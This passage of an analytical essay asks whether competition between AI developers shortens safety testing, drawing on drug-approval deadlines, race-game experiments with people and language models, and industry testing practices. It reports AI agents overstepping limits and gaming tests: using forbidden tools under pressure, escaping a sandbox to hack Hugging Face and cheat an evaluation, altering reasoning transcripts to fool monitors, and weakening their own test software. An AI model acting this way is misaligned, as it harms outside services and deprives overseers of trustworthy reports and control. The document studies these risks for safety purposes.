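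These losses came from hurrying in a field where mistakes are unusually easy to repair. Scientists can measure the protein again, and they don't need permission from whoever rushed the work. The database also publishes a score that helps people spot a poor structure. A lost ability in an AI agent may be as easy to repair, but a change in its goals would probably be harder to reverse.

Structural biologists once had an informal custom for avoiding this problem. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams would usually leave that protein alone. This kept the competition in the early stage, where luck matters and several attempts are useful, and gave the winner time to do the rest properly. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals now try to reduce the disadvantage of coming second by promising not to penalise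 a paper because a rival has published first.

For AI, the old custom would give the first developer with an upgrade a protected period to test it. That seems hard to arrange between companies that keep their best models secret, and the custom didn't survive even among scientists who mostly knew each other.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Medicine offers evidence about deadlines. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide on new drugs by set dates. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that about 14% of drugs approved shortly before these dates later received the FDA's most serious type of warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of other drugs.

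The FDA disputed the numbers almost immediately. It couldn't reproduce them and prepared a detailed letter to the journal, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, pointed out that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline.

Carpenter then published a corrected analysis along with the raw data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that in this analysis, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA had missed many too.

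A dispute over a few drugs matters a great deal here because these percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 belonged in the second group, the gap would shrink from ten percentage points to about four. Only 28% of the drugs in the revised data count as near-deadline approvals, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's remark unless the two sides were counting differently. Carpenter and other colleagues published a follow-up in 2012. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, argue that the follow-up's data contain clear errors and that it leaves out obvious alternative explanations.

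One possible explanation is that reviews tend to run late when a drug raises doubts. Drugs approved near the deadline would then be riskier on average even if reviewers checked them as carefully as any others.

Even if the original finding is right, it is weak evidence about the effects of rivalry. No other agency can approve the drug first and take the FDA's place, and the deadline stays the same when the FDA works faster. The study is at best evidence that more defects get through when time is short, whatever the reason.

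### An AI race with people as the companies

Experiments can set the rules of a race exactly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time:

- A safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice one and a half steps.
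- If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit. If both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average.
- The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, or each got 50 if they tied.
- A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

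A loser kept the earnings from each round and faced no risk of a setback, however recklessly it had played.

The table shows the average total earnings, calculated from these rules, in a nine-round race against a rival that always chooses safe.

| Plan | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

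A single unsafe choice breaks the tie and wins the whole prize at a small risk. As in Armstrong and colleagues' race, each player is tempted to be only slightly less careful than the other, who then has a reason to go a little further. If both end up always choosing unsafe, they earn 61 each at the lowest risk level, but only 27 and 7 each at the two higher levels.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and neither came true. They expected people to choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose it 56% of the time. They also expected people who took bigger gambles in a separate task to choose the unsafe option more often, but they did not.

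One reason for the first result may be that the higher maximum was a weak deterrent. As the table shows, a player who wanted to get just ahead of a safe rival would earn almost as much at 90% as at 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han later added the group with a maximum of 10%, in which people chose unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is barely statistically significant.

The researchers found nothing in the planned comparisons, so they looked for other patterns among the 338 participants. In the clearest one, the odds that a participant would choose unsafe were about 80% to 90% higher after a round in which the rival had done so, at least if the participant's own last choice had been safe. An increase of that size would raise an even chance of choosing unsafe to about 65%.

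This fits the idea that haste spreads from one competitor to the other, but the strength of the effect depends on the method of analysis. In a second analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from one player reacting to the other.

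The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often if both players had chosen the safe one in the previous round, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the main analysis and not significant in another. If only the participant had chosen the unsafe option in the previous round, those who were ahead seem to have been more likely to choose it again.

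A player who is behind would have reason to take risks if, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a loser is not penalized for having been unsafe. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but is only weak evidence for it.

Every participant also had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so their experiment can't show that people take more risks in a race than they would alone.

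An older experiment did vary the competition, and its task was closer to testing. In *Competition for Novelty Reduces Information Sampling in a Research Game* (2019), Tiokhin and Derex had people answer a question about a simple hidden pattern by gathering data, which they could stop doing at any time. More data made a correct answer more likely. People who were racing someone else answered with less data and made more mistakes. Their choice was essentially the same as the battery company's choice of when to stop its trials, and the experiment is the cleanest evidence here that a rival makes people stop sooner. It doesn't show that they stopped too soon for their own good, since someone who expects a rival should stop sooner.

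### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-player game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human figure of 56%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

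The models also responded very differently to the risk of a setback. The next table shows how often players chose unsafe at each level of maximum risk. (The human figures leave out the first round.)

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
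| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This is a sensible way for two copies of the same model to play. At 10%, each earns 61 units if both always choose unsafe, compared with 59 if both always choose safe. At 90%, each would earn only 7 if both always chose unsafe. A player that cared only about beating its opponent would have chosen unsafe at least once even at 90%. But because each model faced a copy of itself, the results don't show how Opus 5 would treat a more aggressive opponent.

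GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about as often as people did, but its opponent's last move did little to predict its next choice, whereas that move was the best predictor for people and for Claude Sonnet 5. Most of the models also played in a narrower range of ways than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns. All 11 appeared among the human players, but three covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games.

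Pham and colleagues' instructions to the models described the executive in charge of each company on a six-step scale from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to gamble was almost unrelated to how they played.

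This may be the most useful result for a developer that lets a model decide when to stop testing. A system prompt that stresses speed could shorten the trials more than any rival does, and the developer could lengthen them again just as easily by changing the prompt. The result also means that these rates don't measure a fixed attitude to safety.

Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. With no special description of the executive, GPT-5-nano took more risks in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%). With a risk-loving executive, it took more risks in the lead, probably because a player that keeps choosing the unsafe option is more likely to take the lead.

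It's unclear how well the seven models that played the race understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in another, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the state of the race after another move only 22% of the time, and expected earnings only 17% of the time. When they gave this model a card with the consequences of each choice already worked out, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%. More capable models would surely make fewer such errors, but nobody has checked this for the seven. Five of them were small, inexpensive versions, so they are a poor guide to what a laboratory's best model would do.

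### Rules under pressure

Unlike both versions of the race, *PropensityBench* (2025) explicitly forbids the unsafe choice. Its nearly 6,000 simulated tasks, from researchers at Scale AI and elsewhere, test whether AI agents break that rule. Each agent has a job to do, a tool it may use and a more dangerous one it has been told to avoid. The permitted tool doesn't get the job done, and a series of messages increases the pressure, for example by shortening the deadline or warning of financial losses.

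On average, the models used the forbidden tool in about 47% of tasks under pressure and 19% without it. The models again differed widely. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 used the tool about 10% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%.

The rise from 19% to 47% is good evidence that pressure makes agents break rules they would otherwise have kept. But the average combines deadlines with several other kinds of pressure. The permitted tool also kept failing, so some agents may have broken the rule because they had no other way to finish, not because they were short of time. The tasks had no competitor, and the models date from 2025.

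An agent could treat a required test period the same way. An agent ordered to finish by Friday but to run two weeks of trials first can't do both, and *PropensityBench* suggests that many models would sometimes drop the trials. A laboratory could prevent this by enforcing the test period with a control the agent can't switch off, which is safer than relying on an instruction.

### From these tests to an agent's own upgrade

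A faulty upgrade might change what an agent wants, but no mistake in these studies could do that to a scientist or player. The race games also leave out most of what makes testing difficult, because their players know the exact odds of a setback and can see which option is unsafe. An agent with a new upgrade has to decide how much evidence is enough without knowing how many defects its trials have missed. Players of Tiokhin and Derex's puzzle face that problem too, but they are people playing for small sums.

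A closer test would give an AI agent a series of new versions of itself, some with hidden defects, and let it spend time on trials before switching. The experimenters would vary only how soon a simulated rival was likely to arrive. With the battery company's numbers, and if the only harm from coming second is missing the gain, a rational agent should test for about 24 days when the rival is expected in 100 days and about seven when it is expected in 10. An agent that tested for only two days against the 10-day rival would be hurrying more than its own interests justified.

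The experimenters could fairly easily make a version worse at a skill such as arithmetic. A change of goals would be harder to study, because the agent would have to care whether its successor shared its goals and believe that the switch was real.

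## How AI developers have tested new models under competition

The closest existing cases to that experiment are AI companies whose models help build the next model. These companies and their outside testers have left some record of how long the tests lasted, although nobody deliberately varies how close a rival is, and people still make the final decision.

Most published accounts of how AI companies test new models cover testing before public release. The companies have published much less about the testing they do before their own researchers start using a model to build the next one.

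### From six months to less than a week

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which came out on 16 April 2025. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the tests.

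OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

That could be true. Cutting 26 weeks of trials to one leaves the same risk of a defect if the trials find defects 26 times as fast. A capability that once took two months to find would then turn up in a little over two days. Automation might speed up tests made up of many short questions that much, but this is less plausible for discoveries that depend on a person thinking of something new to try. METR, which also tested o3 before its release, said it did so in a relatively short time with simple tools. It expected more effort would have brought out better performance, so the tests may have underestimated what the model could do.

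### Days for outsiders, hours for staff

Outside testers were still short of time in early 2026. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo saw nothing alarming in its first tests, but the model's output often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour proved little. Better experiments would have taken much longer to develop, and Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment.

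Competition didn't create the problem of models recognising tests, but twelve days were too few to solve it. Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment instead of waiting for one.

Testing before internal use was even shorter. Later in February, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking an early version of its next large model, Claude Mythos Preview, before letting staff use it widely. In the model's *system card* (the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic described this as its first such review.

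By November the wait was longer. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Dario Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might grow longer. At the battery company's detection rate of 0.1 a day, 24 hours of trials would find about 10% of defects and 14 days about 75%.

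The two periods differ in scope. The February review came before staff used the model widely for any purpose, while the November wait applies only to research that makes future models more capable. The November wait also starts when training ends, so its effect depends largely on whether Anthropic keeps unfinished versions out of that research too. Still, Anthropic lengthened its trials in a year when its rivals were close and its own research was speeding up, whereas a simple account of racing would predict shorter trials.

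### Models that help to test themselves

In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day and reported that early versions had helped its team diagnose test results.

A model whose goals have changed could weaken the tests meant to detect the change. Suppose that 5% of new models have an unwanted change of goals and that the tests catch nine in ten of these. A model that passes then has about a 0.5% chance of having the defect. Now suppose that a model with changed goals works on the test software and spoils half of the tests that would have caught it. The tests then catch only 45% of such models, and a model that passes has a 2.8% chance of having the defect, although the developer sees the same clean result.

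A model can also weaken a test by accident. If staff ask it to repair a test that keeps failing, the model may change the test until it passes, and a hurried reviewer may not notice that the test was failing because of a real fault. A model that can't recognise a certain kind of mistake in its own work also probably won't recognise it in its test results.

Anthropic itself raised the first danger. It considered the practice reasonable given Opus 4.6's abilities and behaviour, but warned that the problem needed attention as models improved and schedules stayed tight. However, some of the evidence of that behaviour came from the tests in question, which weakens this defence.

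It would be safer to finish the test software before the new model exists and have an older model or a person make any later repairs. Developers have had longer to find an older model's faults, though the two models may share a defect that the new one inherited. Either option takes longer than asking the newest model, which is usually the best at programming, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to avoid both.

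Developers are likely to rely more on models as testers. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Its new monitoring system already passes suspicious activity to automated investigators and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes.

Automated investigators may not be very good yet. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who called the AI tools that reviewed the records of one major incident "super, super unreliable". Chan's colleague Sam Manning said that the agents in that incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. An automated investigator that trusts those transcripts is relying on evidence that the agents under investigation produced and may have altered.

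### Why a test before release comes too late

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled environment to cheat on an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag the models' actions. Claude models also hacked three companies during Anthropic's tests, which ran without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions.

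A developer has a good reason to switch off some safeguards during testing, because a filter that blocks hacking requests would hide how well the model can hack. But with those safeguards off, the test itself can do harm. For the battery company, trials are risky only because they take time. If a trial can also let a dangerous agent escape, a longer trial is safer only if the developer can contain the agent.

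Tests made just before release also come too late to prevent some of the harm a model could do inside the company. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in late February, about six weeks before the company announced it publicly. A test in April might have kept a defective model from customers, but it couldn't have undone the model's six weeks of work on Anthropic's code. If that work included training data or software for the next model, the defect could already have spread to that model.

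A customer's copy of a model runs behind filters and usually sees only the customer's files, while a copy inside the laboratory may run without those filters and have access to the company's code and computing clusters. Chan thinks the evaluations published before release may not have reflected where companies actually used their models, and that models inside the laboratories haven't necessarily been through much safety testing. Chan suggested this may have contributed to some of the recent incidents but did not name one.

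Some models never reach the public. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that one of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A company that tests only the models it plans to sell could leave its most capable one untested.

Amodei wants a law that would make companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government block either step. Lifland supports this, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still immature. A rule that only requires an assessment would also let the company, which may be in a hurry, decide how long to spend on it.

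### Promises that depend on rivals

On 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report and one day before the release of o3, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and the safeguards it requires. Under the new version, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

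Anthropic had adopted a similar clause in October 2024. It reasoned that once a rival had created a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to the risk.

This argument works better for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already get instructions for a weapon from one unguarded model, a second such model adds little danger. But if two models each have an independent 10% chance of escaping control and causing a disaster, the total risk is 19%, so the second model adds nine percentage points, almost as much as the ten it would add alone. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor reason to spend less time testing whether a new model's goals have changed.

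OpenAI's conditions should limit how far it could lower its standards under the clause. If every company promised to stay more careful than its least careful rival and kept the promise, none could start a downward spiral. A competitor that had made no such promise still could, and the others would then be free to lower their standards to just above that competitor's. The clause reserves OpenAI's right to lower its standards but doesn't show that it has done so.

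In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its unilateral commitment, made in 2023, not to train models beyond a certain level of danger unless it already had adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

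This is direct evidence that rivalry weakened a safety commitment, because Anthropic cited its rivals as the reason. The new condition is also easy to escape because companies keep their best models secret. Each of three close competitors could sincerely believe that another was ahead, and then none would have to slow down.

Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. NASA's engineers came to accept damaged seals in a similarly gradual way. But a promise gives little protection if the company would break it under pressure, and it may mislead people who rely on it.

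In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the abandoned commitment. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

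In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends staying in the race, calling a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic instead aims for a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy careful practices because those practices attract staff and customers. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Competition could lengthen testing in this way, though the evidence is one executive's account of the company's own recruiting.

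In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic draws others into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He doubts that being first is worth it, since Amodei concedes that a company can also lead by example from second place.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) offers illustrative numbers for Anthropic's side. In this example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, staying in the race raises the overall chance from 60% to about 67%. Staying is worthwhile only if it doesn't speed up the others so much that everyone's chances fall by seven points or more. Most of the disagreement between Amodei and Mowshowitz could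 be about the size of that fall, which nobody has measured.

### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then checked the other tasks one at a time. It also put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for the latest models it intended to release.

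On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company was using smaller runs to test its safeguards. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

These pauses followed accidents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause. Such pauses still matter, because a company that discovers a defect should raise its estimate of the chance of another. If the battery company had 30 clean upgrades and then found a defect in the 31st, its estimate would roughly double, from 2.5% to 4.9%. Its best test length against a 100-day rival would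 rise from 3.2 days to 9.9, if coming second did no further harm. OpenAI had another reason to pause, because early evidence suggested that its coming model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own framework.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

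*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. This is good advice if the companies train their models in similar ways, because one company's accident is then evidence about the others. Amodei also argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since models were then too weak to show the behaviour that researchers now need to study.

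Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects these to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

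Lifland is less impressed. In the AI Futures Project's model, the resulting median delay to dangerous capabilities is only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

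One reason for the difference is that the wait applies to every new frontier model, while the delay to pretraining happens once. The wait also lengthens testing, which the delay does not, because a company that postpones pretraining has no new model to test yet. It can use the time to build better trials and stronger safeguards, which may be just as useful, but it could still adopt the finished model after a single day of testing.

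One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that the delay was a normal gap in Anthropic's training cycle. The company might have finished one set of models and be using its chips for the later stages of their training. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause, since Amodei had announced it so publicly. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the pause is real, but a fake one would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic moving dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment and security work, with more than 100 others following.

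Some employees think this isn't enough. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. Researchers described models that hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

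OpenAI answered that it had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. The pause protects the public from people who would misuse a model, but it does little to address a change in the model's own goals if researchers keep using it internally. A long delay before release can therefore look cautious even if the most important test, the one before internal use, lasted only a day.

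### Haste without a rival

Blaming a short testing period on competition requires knowing that the company would have tested for longer if its rivals had been further behind. Anonymous sources made that claim about OpenAI to the Financial Times, and Anthropic cited its rivals as the reason it changed its policy. Other evidence is harder to interpret.

Anthropic and OpenAI released Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, probably not by chance. But a company can rush to announce a finished product without having cut any tests. Anthropic admitted to time pressure, but its staff could have been hurrying either to beat OpenAI or to meet a date that Anthropic had set for other reasons.

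Investment adds to the pressure to release models quickly. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years. Investors who want a return on that money would push even a monopolist to release models faster, although the pressure is surely greater when customers can switch to a competitor.

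Trials may also have become shorter because developers now release models more often, with smaller changes each time. Suppose the battery company replaces one large upgrade, with a 20% chance of a defect, with ten small ones that each have a 2% chance. If the gains and losses also shrink to a tenth, it should test each small upgrade for about one day instead of 24, even though its rival is no closer than before. But if a defect in a small upgrade could do as much harm as one in the large upgrade, each needs about 22 days of testing. So frequent releases justify short trials only when a small change can't do large damage, which developers shouldn't assume, because a little extra training can change a model's goals.

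The pauses don't show that competition is weak, either. OpenAI stopped after discovering a danger that would have justified stopping even with a close rival. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, which gives no sign that investors expected it to lose the race. But the shares had begun trading only 11 days earlier and may have risen for other reasons. It is unclear from the timing whether critics had any influence. Amodei announced the delay 12 days after the Center for AI Safety's statement, but Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November and may have decided on the delay before the statement appeared.

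OpenAI continues to defend competition in general. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, credit competition with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. Competition could bring all of these benefits and still lead developers to shorten their testing. Altman and Brockman also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

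Better records would make it easier to tell whether rivalry shortens testing. Companies could publish the dates when each model finished training, when staff started using it for research, when outside testers received it and when customers did. If testing repeatedly became shorter in the weeks after a rival's launch, with no change in the tests or the size of the upgrade, that would be strong evidence of racing. The evaluators that Amodei wants inside every frontier company could collect these dates without revealing how the models work.
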